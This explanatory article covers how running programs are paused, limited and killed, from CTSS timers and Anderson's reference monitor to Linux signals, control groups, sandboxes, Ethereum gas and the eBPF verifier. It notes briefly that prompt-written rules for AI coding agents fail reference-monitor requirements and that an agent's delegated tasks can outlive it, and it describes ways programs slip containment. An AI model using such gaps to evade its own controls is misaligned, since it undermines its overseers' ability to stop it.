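# Limiting and stopping running software: runtime limits, hardware limits and human intervention

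## What it takes to limit or stop a running program

Stopping a running program requires something outside it that can act on it. This can be the operating system that runs the program, hardware the program does not control, or a person who pauses, changes or ends it. Computer engineers have built such controls since at least the early 1960s, and web servers, spacecraft, trading systems and AI models now run with them. The simplest example of a program that needs them is one stuck in a loop.

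Harvard CS 61, a university course on computer systems, uses a program that loops forever to explain why operating systems need help from hardware. On an ordinary PC processor, the loop is a single two-byte instruction that jumps to itself. A processor carries out one instruction after another as fast as it can, and the operating system doesn't check them first. Without help from hardware, a processor that reached that jump would repeat it forever and never run another instruction.

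### Getting the processor back

A *process* is a running program, with its own memory and an identity by which the operating system can limit or end it. The *kernel* is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls all processes. But the kernel is also software, and while a process occupies the processor, the kernel is not running and cannot intervene. The textbook chapter *Mechanism* presents this as the central problem (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019).

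Some operating systems regained the processor only when the running program made a *system call* or caused an error, such as a division by zero. A system call asks the kernel to do something a process normally cannot do itself, such as read a file or start another process. Either event hands the processor to the kernel, which can then run something else. Early Macintosh systems worked this way, and Reineke's *Limited Direct Execution* also lists Windows 3.x and the Atari ST. If a program enters an endless loop that makes no system calls and causes no errors, it keeps the processor, and the only remedy is to restart the machine, which also ends every other program.

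A separate hardware timer is the better remedy. When the machine starts, the kernel sets the timer to go off at short intervals, perhaps every millisecond, and specifies the kernel code that the processor must run each time. When the timer goes off, it causes a *timer interrupt*, in which the processor pauses the current process, saves the contents of its registers (small internal stores) and starts that kernel code. The kernel can then resume the same process, or load the saved registers of a different one and resume that instead. The interrupted process later continues exactly where it left off.

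CS 61 shows that much of a processor's protection machinery follows from the need to protect the timer. If a faulty or hostile process could set the timer, it could switch it off or set it to go off once a year, so only the kernel may set it. Kernel and process both reach the processor as plain instructions, so the processor uses *privilege modes* to tell them apart. In kernel mode, it carries out any instruction. In user mode, an attempt to set the timer or operate a disk directly raises an exception, which hands control to the kernel, and the kernel usually ends the process.

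A system call is the one regular way for a process to enter the kernel. The process puts the number of the service in an agreed place and executes a trap instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps into the kernel in a single step. The process cannot choose where the jump lands, because the kernel fills in a table of entry points at start-up and only code running in kernel mode can change it. If a process could choose, it might enter the file-reading code just after the permission check.

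The kernel code that handles the timer's interrupts is stored in memory, so a process that could write to that memory could replace the code with its own. With *memory protection*, the hardware checks the addresses a process uses and blocks access to any memory the kernel has not allotted to that process.

### The Compatible Time-Sharing System

Programmers at MIT met these problems on a real machine in the early 1960s. Large computers then ran jobs in batches, and each programming error usually took several hours, or even a whole day, to remove. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) describes an alternative in which several people at typewriters share one computer. A supervisor program, an early kernel, runs each person's program in turn for a fraction of a second. The system became the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS. The group demonstrated a first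 version on an IBM 709 in November 1961. The 1962 paper describes the newer IBM 7090, although CTSS did not work on that machine until the autumn, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Fernando Jose Corbató*.

Software alone could not reliably stop a job on MIT's existing batch system. In *The IBM 7094 and CTSS*, Van Vleck (2025) recalls from his years there that the system loaded a small routine next to each job to end any job that overran its time estimate. But each job controlled the whole machine, including the memory that held the routine, so a faulty job could overwrite the routine.

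MIT's computer had two additions that IBM did not include in the standard machine. One was a clock that could interrupt the running program. The other was a special mode for user programs, with memory protection and a trap on every attempt to operate input or output equipment. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System*, the 1963 programmer's guide by Corbató, Daggett and colleagues, describes both. The clock added one to a count in memory sixty times a second and interrupted the processor when the count overflowed. The supervisor used it to divide computing time into slices of about 200 milliseconds, or twelve ticks. The hardware treated memory as blocks of 256 words, and two registers held the numbers of the blocks that bounded the current user's program. The supervisor switched the machine into the special mode just before starting that program. After that, any use of an address outside the bounds,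 or any attempt to change the registers or the mode, returned the machine to normal mode and gave control to the supervisor.

The designers also used the trap to let user programs request services from the supervisor. A program deliberately executed a forbidden instruction with the name of the service attached. The hardware treated this as a violation, and the supervisor recognised the pattern and carried out the request.

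The timer could not stop every program, because one instruction, a form of "execute", put the processor into a state that no interrupt could break. Van Vleck writes that the staff warned people not to use the instruction. When somebody did, the whole system froze until an operator reset the machine by hand, and every active user lost their work. A timer guarantees the return of control only if the processor responds to it at every point in every program.

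Even a timer that always works interrupts healthy and faulty programs alike, and the supervisor cannot distinguish a loop from a long calculation. CTSS moved long-running programs down a series of queues. A program that used up its turn without responding to its user dropped to the next queue, where turns came later but lasted twice as long. A looping program would therefore drop to the last queue and stop delaying the others, but the queues would not end it, so the user had to. The user could type a request to compare the computer time used with the time on the clock (2.005 minutes in the last 5.725, in the guide's example), and could stop the program by sending a "quit signal". On one model of terminal, the user did this by pressing the break key. On another, if the typewriter was busy printing, the user pressed a red button on a box in front of the keyboard.

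### Runtime limits, hardware limits and human intervention

CTSS already had all three kinds of control. A *runtime limit* is one that the system running the program enforces on its time, memory, steps or permitted actions, such as the supervisor's time slice. A *hardware limit* is one that a circuit or device enforces and that the program cannot change by its own instructions, such as the bounds on memory. *Human intervention* is a person pausing, changing or ending a program while it runs, for example with the quit signal.

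In practice these depend on one another, as an ordinary kill command shows. A person sees that a process is stuck in a loop and types a command naming it. That command is itself a program and needs processor time. On a machine with one processor, the time has to come from the looping process, and the timer interrupt takes it away. The command then makes a system call. The kernel checks that this person may end this process, then ends it (on Linux, by way of a message called a signal) and reclaims its memory. The person's decision would never reach the process without the timer, which the process could have disabled beforehand if there were no privilege modes.

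Hardware also depends on software to stop a program. A timer only starts some kernel code, and that code determines what happens next. A limit on total running time takes effect without anyone watching, but someone has to choose the limit without knowing which program will reach it. The operator who reset the frozen IBM machine by hand bypassed the kernel entirely, which is the advantage of a physical reset, but everyone lost their work.

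### The reference monitor

The examples so far involve programs that misbehave by mistake. CTSS users shared a machine with colleagues, and a program stuck in a loop by accident is not written to get round the timer. The US Air Force had a harder problem around 1970, because it wanted people with different security clearances to share computers on which they could write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's finding that the controls in commercial systems could contain accidents but not attacks, since their designers had never seriously considered that a user might try to take over the machine.

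Anderson proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He required that the mechanism be invoked for every access, that it be tamper-proof, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

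His example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, which fell short on all three counts:

- **Always invoked.** The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory. But for input and output the program called on the supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that check switched off. A user who could trick the supervisor into fetching somebody else's data met no further check.
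- **Small enough to verify.** One could reply that the supervisor was itself the checking mechanism. In that case the mechanism, with its supporting software, came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely.
- **Tamper-proof.** Here Anderson simply pointed to the number of test attacks on GCOS III that had succeeded. An attacker who gains the supervisor's privileges, as Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explains, can add to parts of the operating system or replace them for a while.

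The size requirement is more important than it may look beside the other two, because people can be confident in a mechanism only by examining it, and they can only do that with a small one. Anderson argued that testing could not provide this confidence. Teams hired to break into systems had succeeded every time he knew of, and a failure would have shown only that the state of the system was unknown, since the next team might be better. The requirements are still in use. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI coding agents and concludes that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of them.

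Anderson acknowledged that his scheme relied on several assumptions, including working hardware and a reliable way to identify each user. The scheme is also limited because a reference monitor checks permissions, so it won't stop a program that does damage using only permissions it properly holds.

### Pausing, ending, modifying and undoing

"Stopping" a program can mean several things, and CTSS had names for two of them. A *dormant* program had stopped running, but the supervisor kept its memory and the state of the machine so that the user could inspect it, alter it or start it again. A *dead* program had ended, and the supervisor had discarded its memory and machine state. The quit signal normally made a program dormant. Because this only pauses the program, a person who stops a healthy one by mistake loses only a little time. Ending a program frees the machine's resources but destroys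 the evidence of what went wrong. Modifying means changing the program or its data so that it behaves differently when it continues.

Ending a program does not reverse its *external effects*, which are results outside the program, such as a sent email or a completed trade. Restoring an old copy of the program does not reverse them either. CTSS users had one command that saved the complete state of a dormant program and another that restored it, so they could return a program to an earlier point. This restored only the program's internal state, and anything the typewriter had already printed stayed on the paper.

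The number of external effects depends largely on how long harmful behaviour goes unnoticed (*detection time*) and how long it then takes to stop (*stopping time*). A faster stop button shortens only the stopping time. If a fault goes unnoticed for a day, stopping the program in a second rather than a minute makes little difference.

Cases differ in five ways: who notices the fault, who decides to stop the program, what carries out that decision, whether the program can interfere, and what has already happened outside the program.

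In 1966, an administrator's mistake on CTSS swapped the file of users' passwords with the message of the day, and the system began to show everybody's password to each person who logged in. Bill Mathews, a user from another project, noticed and immediately decided on his own to stop the system. He used the forbidden "execute" instruction, which froze the machine in a way that neither a program nor the supervisor could interfere with. But stopping the system could not undo the exposure of passwords it had already shown, and Van Vleck, who tells the story, had to spend several hours of a Friday evening changing them.

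## Ending a process on a Linux server

On a modern server, an operator can usually stop one faulty program and leave the others running, which Mathews could not do on CTSS. Linux, the operating system on most web servers, has several mechanisms for this, and each can fail in a different way.

For example, a website where people upload photographs might use a separate program, the converter, to shrink each picture for display. A damaged file sends the converter into an endless loop. Each pass takes a little more memory and frees none, so memory use grows by about 10 MB a second. The first symptom is that new photographs stop appearing. Someone complains, and eight minutes after the loop began, the operator logs in and lists the running processes. The converter, process 4127, is using 100% of one processor and almost 5 GB of memory.

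Like CTSS, Linux cannot distinguish an endless loop from a long calculation. The operator recognises the fault only because they know the job normally takes two seconds. Detection has therefore already taken eight minutes, regardless of how long it takes to stop the process.

### How the operator gets a turn

The operator can still log in because the timer interrupt keeps taking the processor away from the loop. The *scheduler*, the part of the kernel that chooses which process runs next, tracks how much time each process has used. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Scheduler* explains that Linux's earlier scheduler ran whichever process had run least so far. In version 6.6, Linux began to move to a newer method, described in the same documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*. The scheduler computes a "lag" for each process, which is positive if the process has had less than its fair share of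 time and negative if it has had more. A process with negative lag has to wait. The scheduler gives each of the others a virtual deadline and runs the one with the earliest deadline. Two busy processes of equal priority on one processor therefore each get about half of its time.

When another process should run, the kernel sets a flag on the current one and checks that flag at certain moments, such as the timer tick or the return from a system call. Corbet (2024) explains in *The long road to lazy preemption* that kernels of that time, in their usual settings, could switch away from a process running kernel code only where programmers had inserted a call to allow it. The kernel contained hundreds of these calls, and a long piece of kernel work without one could delay everything else on that processor. Alden (2026) reports in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window* that Linux 7.0 changed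 this on most types of processor by offering only two modes, both of which allow a switch almost anywhere in the kernel. The modes differ mainly in whether an ordinary switch happens at once or waits for the next tick.

### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

The operator types `kill 4127`. Despite its name, this command only sends a *signal*, a numbered message that the kernel delivers to a process. The default signal is SIGTERM, a request to terminate.

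The kernel first records the signal as pending. It looks for pending signals whenever a process is about to go from kernel mode back to user mode, and a looping process does that after every timer interrupt. If the program has made no arrangements for SIGTERM, the kernel ends it there. But a program may ignore the signal, block it for a while, or register a *handler*, a function of its own that runs when the signal arrives. Linux man-pages' *signal(7)* sets out how a handler runs:

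1. The kernel removes the signal from the pending set and saves the process's registers, including the address of its next instruction, in the process's own memory.
2. It replaces that address with the start of the handler and returns to user mode, so the handler runs.
3. When the handler finishes, a system call restores the saved registers, and the program carries on from where it was.

A program that catches SIGTERM ends only if its own code ends it. Linux allows this because many programs need to finish something first. A database may need to complete a write, and the converter should delete the half-made picture. Often the handler only sets a variable, which the program checks after each job. This works well when jobs finish, but process 4127 never finishes its job, so it never reaches the check. Sending SIGTERM again won't help. If the program has blocked the signal, the kernel keeps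 only one copy pending and discards the rest.

The operator next sends SIGKILL, which a process cannot catch, block or ignore. The kernel ends the process itself, so none of the program's own code has to run. Process 4127 disappears within milliseconds, and the kernel takes back its memory and closes its files and network connections. A process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGSTOP either, but that signal only pauses the process, much as the quit signal did on CTSS, and SIGCONT resumes it.

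SIGKILL also prevents the program from cleaning up. The unfinished picture stays on the disk, perhaps with a lock file that stops the next converter from starting. *Signals*, a chapter of an older guide to the Linux command line, therefore advises starting with the least dangerous signal. An operator who wants to find the cause can try SIGQUIT before SIGKILL. Its default action saves the process's memory to a file and ends the process, although a program can catch this signal too.

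There is also a small risk of ending the wrong process. Linux reuses process numbers, so if process 4127 exits just before the operator presses return, another process may already have its number. Software that manages other processes can avoid this with a newer system call that takes a reference to a specific process instead of a number.

### When SIGKILL is not enough

SIGKILL can appear to do nothing when a process is in *uninterruptible sleep*, which process listings show as the letter D. A process may enter this state while it waits inside the kernel for data from a disk or a network file server. The kernel does not act on any signal to the process until the wait ends. Ending it early could leave data that other processes share half-changed, or let the device write into memory that the process has given up. These waits usually last milliseconds, but if the disk has failed or the file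 server has become unreachable, they can last for hours, and the operator has to repair the connection or restart the machine. Since 2008 the kernel has had a "killable" form of this sleep, which a fatal signal can end, but kernel programmers have to choose it for each wait.

A *zombie* is a process that has already ended but stays in the process listing until its parent process collects its exit status. It is mostly harmless and uses no processor time. Sending it SIGKILL has no effect.

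Child processes are a more common problem. The converter may have started a helper for each picture, and a signal sent to the converter does not reach the helpers. When a parent ends, the kernel gives its children a new parent, usually process 1, and they keep running. If the loop was in a helper, ending the converter does not stop it. The operator can also send a signal to a whole *process group*, which children join by default, but a child can leave its group with a single system call.

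A program that has been killed may start again. On most Linux servers, a service manager, usually systemd, starts the long-running programs and can restart any that end. Under one common setting, systemd restarts a program only after a failure, which includes death by SIGKILL but not death by SIGTERM, which it counts as a normal exit. The restarted converter may then pick up the same damaged file. To prevent this, the operator can stop the service through systemd, which sends SIGTERM, waits (90 seconds by default), sends SIGKILL to any remaining processes and does not restart the service.

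A signal does not stop work that the program has already handed to another machine. If the converter sent a long query to a database server, the server may keep working on it and may detect that the converter has exited only when it tries to return the answer. An email in a mail server's queue will still go out, and tasks that an AI agent has started elsewhere can keep running after the agent stops. The operator has to find each piece of work and cancel it on the machine where it runs.

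### Ending a whole family at once

Linux can treat a program and all its descendants as one unit, a *control group*. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's reference document on the subject, that every process belongs to exactly one control group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. The groups form a tree, which appears on the server as directories, and an operator controls a group by writing to files in its directory. Systemd gives each service its own group, so the converter and its helpers are already in the same one.

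Writing a 1 to the file `cgroup.kill` sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in all the groups below it. This is safer than listing the processes and ending them one by one, because they can start new processes between the listing and the last signal. The kernel handles processes that are started or moved between groups during the kill. The group's `populated` field changes to 0 when no live processes remain in it or in the groups below it. A process in uninterruptible sleep would keep the field at 1.

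An operator who isn't sure that the converter is faulty can write a 1 to `cgroup.freeze` instead. This stops all the processes in the group until someone unfreezes them, though it may take a moment to take effect. The operator can then examine the converter and either resume it or end it with SIGKILL, which still works on frozen processes.

A program could defeat this by moving itself to another control group. The kernel lets an ordinary user's process move only if it can write to a control file in the nearest group that contains both the old group and the new one. An administrator can withhold that access. The check does not apply to a process with full administrator rights, so a control group is a weak way to contain one.

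### Limits set in advance

A suitable limit would have stopped the converter before anyone complained. The oldest kind on Linux is the *resource limit*, which applies to a single process. An administrator might set a soft limit of 60 seconds of processor time and a hard limit of 70. At 60 seconds the kernel sends SIGXCPU, which ends the process by default, but the program can catch the signal and continue. In that case, the kernel repeats the signal every second and sends SIGKILL at 70. The loop would have lasted little more than a minute. But a child process inherits the limits and starts its own count at zero, so a program that keeps starting new processes may never reach them.

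Control groups avoid this by counting a process and its descendants together. To limit processor time, the administrator sets a quota and a period. With a quota of 50 ms in every 100 ms period, the looping converter runs for 50 ms, and the kernel then pauses it until the next period. It gets half a processor, so a job that needs 10 seconds of processor time takes about 20. If the converter used two processors at once, it would use up the quota in 25 ms and wait for the other 75. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control* adds that a group can briefly exceed its quota, typically by at most 1 ms per processor, if it left some unused earlier.

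A quota of this kind slows a process but never ends it, so the loop would continue at half speed and use twelve hours of processor time each day. The quota also applies mainly to ordinary processes, and Heo notes that it does not cover those under Linux's real-time scheduling rules.

A memory limit can lead the kernel to end a program. Suppose the administrator gives the converter's group a maximum of 1,000 MB. At half speed, the loop uses about 5 MB more each second, so it reaches the maximum after about 200 seconds. The kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory, for example by discarding copies of files that it can read again from the disk. A program that only reads large files can therefore stay at its maximum indefinitely. The converter's memory holds its own data, which the kernel cannot discard, though it can move some to disk if the server has space set aside for that.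 When the kernel can free no more, it calls the *out-of-memory killer*, a routine that chooses a process and ends it with SIGKILL.

The administrator can also set a lower threshold, say 800 MB, above which the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory from it. Crossing this threshold never triggers the out-of-memory killer. Heo recommends setting it when another program monitors the group and can either grant more memory or end the work. Without such a program, the converter might become very slow.

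The out-of-memory killer gives each process a score from 0 to 1,000, roughly its share of the allowed memory in thousandths, and ends the process with the highest score. If the converter uses 700 MB of its group's 1,000 MB limit and two helpers use 250 MB and 50 MB, the scores are 700, 250 and 50, and the killer ends the converter. An administrator can adjust a process's score by between −1,000 and +1,000, as the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)* describes. An adjustment of −500 would reduce the converter's score to 200, so the killer would end the larger helper instead. An adjustment of −1,000 exempts a process. Marcus Folkesson explains on his blog that the kernel never chooses its own threads or process 1.

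The largest process may not be the faulty one. Suppose the server has 16 GB of memory and no disk space set aside to extend it, a healthy database uses 8 GB, and everything else except the converter uses 2 GB. Without a limit on its group, the converter takes the remaining 6 GB in ten minutes. Its score is then about 375 and the database's is 500, so the kernel ends the database, and the converter grows into the freed space. A limit on the converter's group prevents this, because the out-of-memory killer then chooses only among that group's processes. Older kernels also considered how long a process had been running and how many children it had created, but Linux dropped both factors in version 2.6.36, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score(5)* (2025). A process's age might have helped to protect the database, but neither factor shows which program is faulty.

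Ending only one process in a group can leave the others running without a process they need. A further setting makes the kernel end the whole group together, except for processes with an adjustment of −1,000. Systemd may still restart the converter, since it treats this as a failure. By default, it stops restarting a service that starts more than five times in ten seconds, but a converter that fails every 200 seconds stays well below that limit. It could fail on the same picture all night without harming the database, but no new photographs would appear until someone removed the file.

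### Filters, containers and virtual machines

These limits control how much a program uses, but a program can do a great deal of damage with very little memory. Someone may have built the damaged picture to make the converter carry out instructions hidden in the file. In that case, the administrator needs to restrict what the converter can access.

A *system-call filter* does this at the entrance to the kernel. The program, or whatever starts it, gives the kernel a short set of rules, and the kernel checks each system call against them before carrying it out. The kernel can refuse a call or end the process. The process cannot remove the filter, and its children inherit it. The converter needs to read and write pictures, so the filter could stop it from starting other programs or opening network connections. But the rules can test only which call a program makes and the numbers it passes,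 not the file name that one of those numbers points to.

System-call filters also cannot block individual requests made through io_uring, a faster Linux interface. A program using io_uring places requests in a queue that it shares with the kernel instead of making a system call for each one. Alden writes that administrators who rely on filters typically switch io_uring off altogether. Linux 7.0 added a separate way to filter these requests.

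A *container* gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the list of running processes, and usually comes with a control group and a system-call filter. The converter would see only its own folder and its own helpers, but it would still use the same kernel as everything else on the server. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware that a program called a *hypervisor* provides. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls everything inside the virtual machine, but still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host.

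| Boundary | What the program shares with the host | What must be free of faults |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | The kernel, and any files and networks that the remaining calls can reach | The filter's rules, and the kernel code behind every call they allow |
| Container | The kernel | The container's settings, and the parts of the kernel that its processes can use |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware and the hypervisor | The hypervisor, including its simulated devices, and the hardware |

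All three, and especially the first two, have trouble meeting Anderson's requirement that people be able to examine the whole mechanism. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the supervisor he judged too big to examine, although any one server runs only part of that code. A filter helps by reducing how much of the kernel a program can reach. A virtual machine usually exposes less of the host's code than a container does, but if the host runs Linux, the hypervisor relies on the host's kernel. Processor flaws have also sometimes weakened the boundaries between processes and between virtual machines.

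A virtual machine on a Linux host is typically an ordinary process, so sending it SIGKILL from the host ends it along with its kernel and everything running inside, whatever state they are in. But isolation in a virtual machine does not prevent actions that the administrator has permitted. If the converter may write to the website's database, an attacker who controls the converter can fill the database with false records from inside a virtual machine, and those records will remain after the virtual machine is killed.

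## Programs that are bound to end: Ethereum gas and the Linux eBPF verifier

Neither CTSS nor Linux can reliably distinguish an endless loop from a long calculation, and better engineering would not remove the problem. Determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop is called the *halting problem*. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general method can solve it. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a program will end has to get it some other way. Ethereum, a network of computers that runs programs submitted by strangers, counts each program's steps and stops it at a limit. The Linux kernel's eBPF feature accepts only programs that it can show will end.

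### The halting problem

Suppose somebody had written a checker that takes any program and any input and, after a finite time, correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, called Contrary, that takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.

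When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but many programs are easy to classify, such as the two-byte loop from CS 61, which never ends, or a program that prints one line and exits. Nobody can yet classify some others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove since 1742, states that no such number exists. Certifying this short program as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran a version for a million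 steps without it performing the forbidden action, but that doesn't rule out its doing so later.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the halting problem is solvable for them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, and a program that returns to an earlier state with no new input will repeat forever. But checking for a repeated state can take too long to be practical, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

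### Counting steps or restricting programs

A step limit replaces the question "will this program stop?" with "will it stop within a million steps?" Running the program for a million steps answers the second question, and Pérez-Acle proves that no faster method is always right. As in Turing's proof, a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that finishes well before the limit is wrong about that program. He also tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was right every time. At every limit, each of the other seven was wrong about the program written to defeat it.

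A fast checker must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. The second approach uses a checker that accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program will end. Every accepted program is then certain to end, but the checker also rejects some programs that would have ended.

Hard cases seem to be rare unless someone creates them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% of those he could classify performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. Random programs are not much like the ones people write, so these percentages may not apply to real software. Ethereum and the Linux kernel must also withstand programs written to defeat the check.

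### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum keeps a shared record of accounts and of small programs called *smart contracts*. Anyone can send a *transaction* that runs a contract. Computers called *validators* group transactions into blocks, and every computer that checks a block reruns its transactions and must get the same result. An endless loop in a contract would stall all of them. A limit in seconds would not work, because a fast computer would get further than a slow one in the same time and the two would get different results.

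Ethereum therefore measures computation in *gas*. Each operation costs the same amount of gas on every computer. Adding two numbers costs 3 gas, while storing a new value permanently costs more than 20,000, because every computer that holds the record has to keep it. The sender of a transaction chooses a gas limit and the highest price they will pay per unit, and must have enough money in their account to cover the whole limit. The software subtracts a base cost of 21,000 gas from the limit, then subtracts the cost of each operation before carrying it out. If too little gas remains for the next operation, execution stops. If the program finishes first, the sender does not pay for the unused gas.

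For example, suppose someone sends a transaction with a limit of 1,000,000 gas to a contract that contains an endless loop, and each pass costs 100 gas. Ignoring any other charges, the loop completes

(1,000,000 − 21,000) ÷ 100 = 9,790 passes

and stops when it tries to begin the next one. Ethereum then reverts every change the contract made, including payments to other accounts and newly stored values. The sender still pays for all 1,000,000 gas. At a price of one billionth of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit, that is 0.001 ether. The fee remains due because the validators did the work of 9,790 passes. If failed transactions were free, an attacker could keep the whole network busy with endless loops at no cost.

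A contract that detects an error can also stop itself and revert its changes, and the sender then pays only for the gas used so far. When one contract calls another, it passes on some of its gas but always keeps at least one sixty-fourth. If the second contract runs out of gas, Ethereum reverts only that contract's changes, and the first can continue. The first contract's programmer therefore has to include a check for whether the call succeeded.

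This is a much cleaner stop than SIGKILL, which left the converter's half-made picture on the disk. Ethereum can revert everything because a transaction's direct effects are all entries in a record that Ethereum keeps. But the limit only detects when a transaction runs out of gas, so a harmful transaction that finishes within its limit is not reverted. In 2016, an attacker used such transactions to drain money from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract.

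Ethereum limits the gas of transactions and blocks. Since the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, no transaction may have a limit above 16,777,216 gas, so the loop in the example could not complete more than 167,562 passes. The block limit caps the total for all transactions in a block. The Block's *Ethereum hits 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move* explains that validators can change this limit through their own settings, without a major upgrade, once more than half of them signal support. The limit rose from 30 million to 36 million in February 2025 and later to 45 million. It reached 60 million on 25 November, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*, and the Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026) still gave that figure in February 2026. A block of that size has room for three transactions at the maximum limit.

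A gas limit restricts a program's running time only if the gas charged for each operation matches the work it takes. In the autumn of 2016, attackers slowed the Ethereum network with operations that used little gas but needed slow reads from disk, and the developers responded by raising the gas charges for those operations. The developers are still adjusting gas charges, and an upgrade called Glamsterdam includes changes that should make them better reflect the work of execution. It went live on one test network on 6 October 2026, but the developers postponed its activation on a second, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Hoodi Testnet Announcement* (2026).

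### The eBPF verifier

Stopping a program partway is riskier inside an operating system kernel, which has no general way to undo what the program has already done. eBPF lets users load small programs into a running Linux kernel, for example to count network packets or discard unwanted ones as they arrive. The system-call filters on the Linux server use an older, simpler form in which programs can only jump forwards, so they always reach the end. An eBPF program runs in kernel mode, where SIGKILL cannot interrupt it, so a kernel component called the *verifier* examines each program before it runs.

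The verifier starts at the first instruction and works through the paths the program could take. For each register, it records what kind of value it may hold, such as a number or the address of a certain piece of memory, and its smallest and largest possible values. Suppose a program reads one byte from a packet and uses it to choose an entry in a table of 64. A byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a test for whether the byte is below 64, the verifier follows both outcomes and allows the table lookup only on the path where the range is now 0 to 63.

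The number of paths can double at every test, so twenty tests in a row can give 1,048,576 paths. To reduce the work, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction that it has already checked under conditions at least as broad. It also limits how much checking it does, and rejects any program that would need more.

At first an eBPF program could contain no more than 4,096 instructions and no loops, so programmers had the compiler write out a loop's body once for each pass. Linux 5.2, released in 2019, raised the number of instructions the verifier would follow from 131,072 to a million for users with the necessary privileges. An instruction counts each time the verifier follows it. Linux 5.3 then allowed loops that the verifier could follow to the end. A loop of 10 instructions and 1,000 passes uses about 10,000 of the million. With 200,000 passes it would need two million,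 so the verifier would normally reject it even though it would end.

In 2022, Linux 5.17 introduced a different kind of loop, in which a program calls a kernel function that repeats a piece of code a stated number of times, up to 8,388,608. The verifier does not have to follow every pass. If one of these loops runs inside another, the total can reach about 70 trillion passes, which would take more than 19 hours at a billionth of a second each. The program is certain to end, but the server could stop responding while it runs.

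The verifier also rejects safe programs for reasons unrelated to loops. For example, a program might take a number *x* between 0 and 10, calculate *y* = 10 − *x*, and use *x* + *y* as a position in a table. The sum is always 10, but the verifier records only that each number lies between 0 and 10. It therefore calculates that the sum could be as high as 20, and rejects the program if the table is too short for that. The programmer has to add an unnecessary test to get the program accepted. Pérez-Acle shows that every sound checker rejects some safe programs, however many rules its designers add.

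Errors in the verifier are much more serious than unnecessary rejections. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul found that the verifier calculated the wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations. An attacker could use such an error to make the verifier treat a register as containing 0 when it contained 1. Multiplying that register by 5,000 gives 0 in the verifier's calculation and 5,000 in the running program. If the program adds the result to a memory address, it reaches memory that the verifier never approved. The kernel checks little else once a program has passed, so an ordinary user could read and change kernel memory and take over the machine.

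Researchers found similar errors over the next two years. Since Linux 5.16, the kernel's default settings have prevented ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. The verifier has the problem Anderson described with large checking mechanisms. Its main source file has more than 20,000 lines, and an error in almost any of its range calculations could admit a hostile program. A mistake in a gas price can slow Ethereum down, but it does not give the sender control of the validators' computers.

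### What a runtime monitor can enforce

The eBPF verifier checks a program before it runs, while Ethereum counts gas during the run. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what any mechanism that acts during the run can achieve. He considered monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and end the program if the step would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system controls work this way.

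Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that a certain bad thing never happens. They cannot enforce *liveness properties*, which are rules that a good thing eventually happens. A monitor can end a program just before the step that would break a safety property. But a program breaks a liveness property by putting something off forever, and because the monitor has information only about the steps so far, it can never rule out that the program will do it later.

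One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in a state that allows everything and switches to the other when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor ends it. In another example, a seller's program has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can end the program if it does anything other than provide the service, but it cannot make the program provide the service, because the program could stop instead.

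Ending programs too readily never breaks a safety rule. A monitor that ended every program at its first step would enforce every safety rule, but the programs would do no useful work.

Some rules fall outside both groups because they depend on more than one run. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have published if the secret had been different, but a monitor observes only the current run. In practice, monitors enforce stricter rules, such as the ban on sending messages, which also block some harmless programs.

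Whether a monitor can enforce a limit also depends on the unit of measurement. A monitor can enforce a rule that no user waits more than a thousand program steps for a resource, because it can stop the program before step 1,001, but it cannot enforce the same rule in seconds, because the user's wait continues after the program has stopped. An ordinary timer can still limit how many seconds the program itself runs. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this distinction into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

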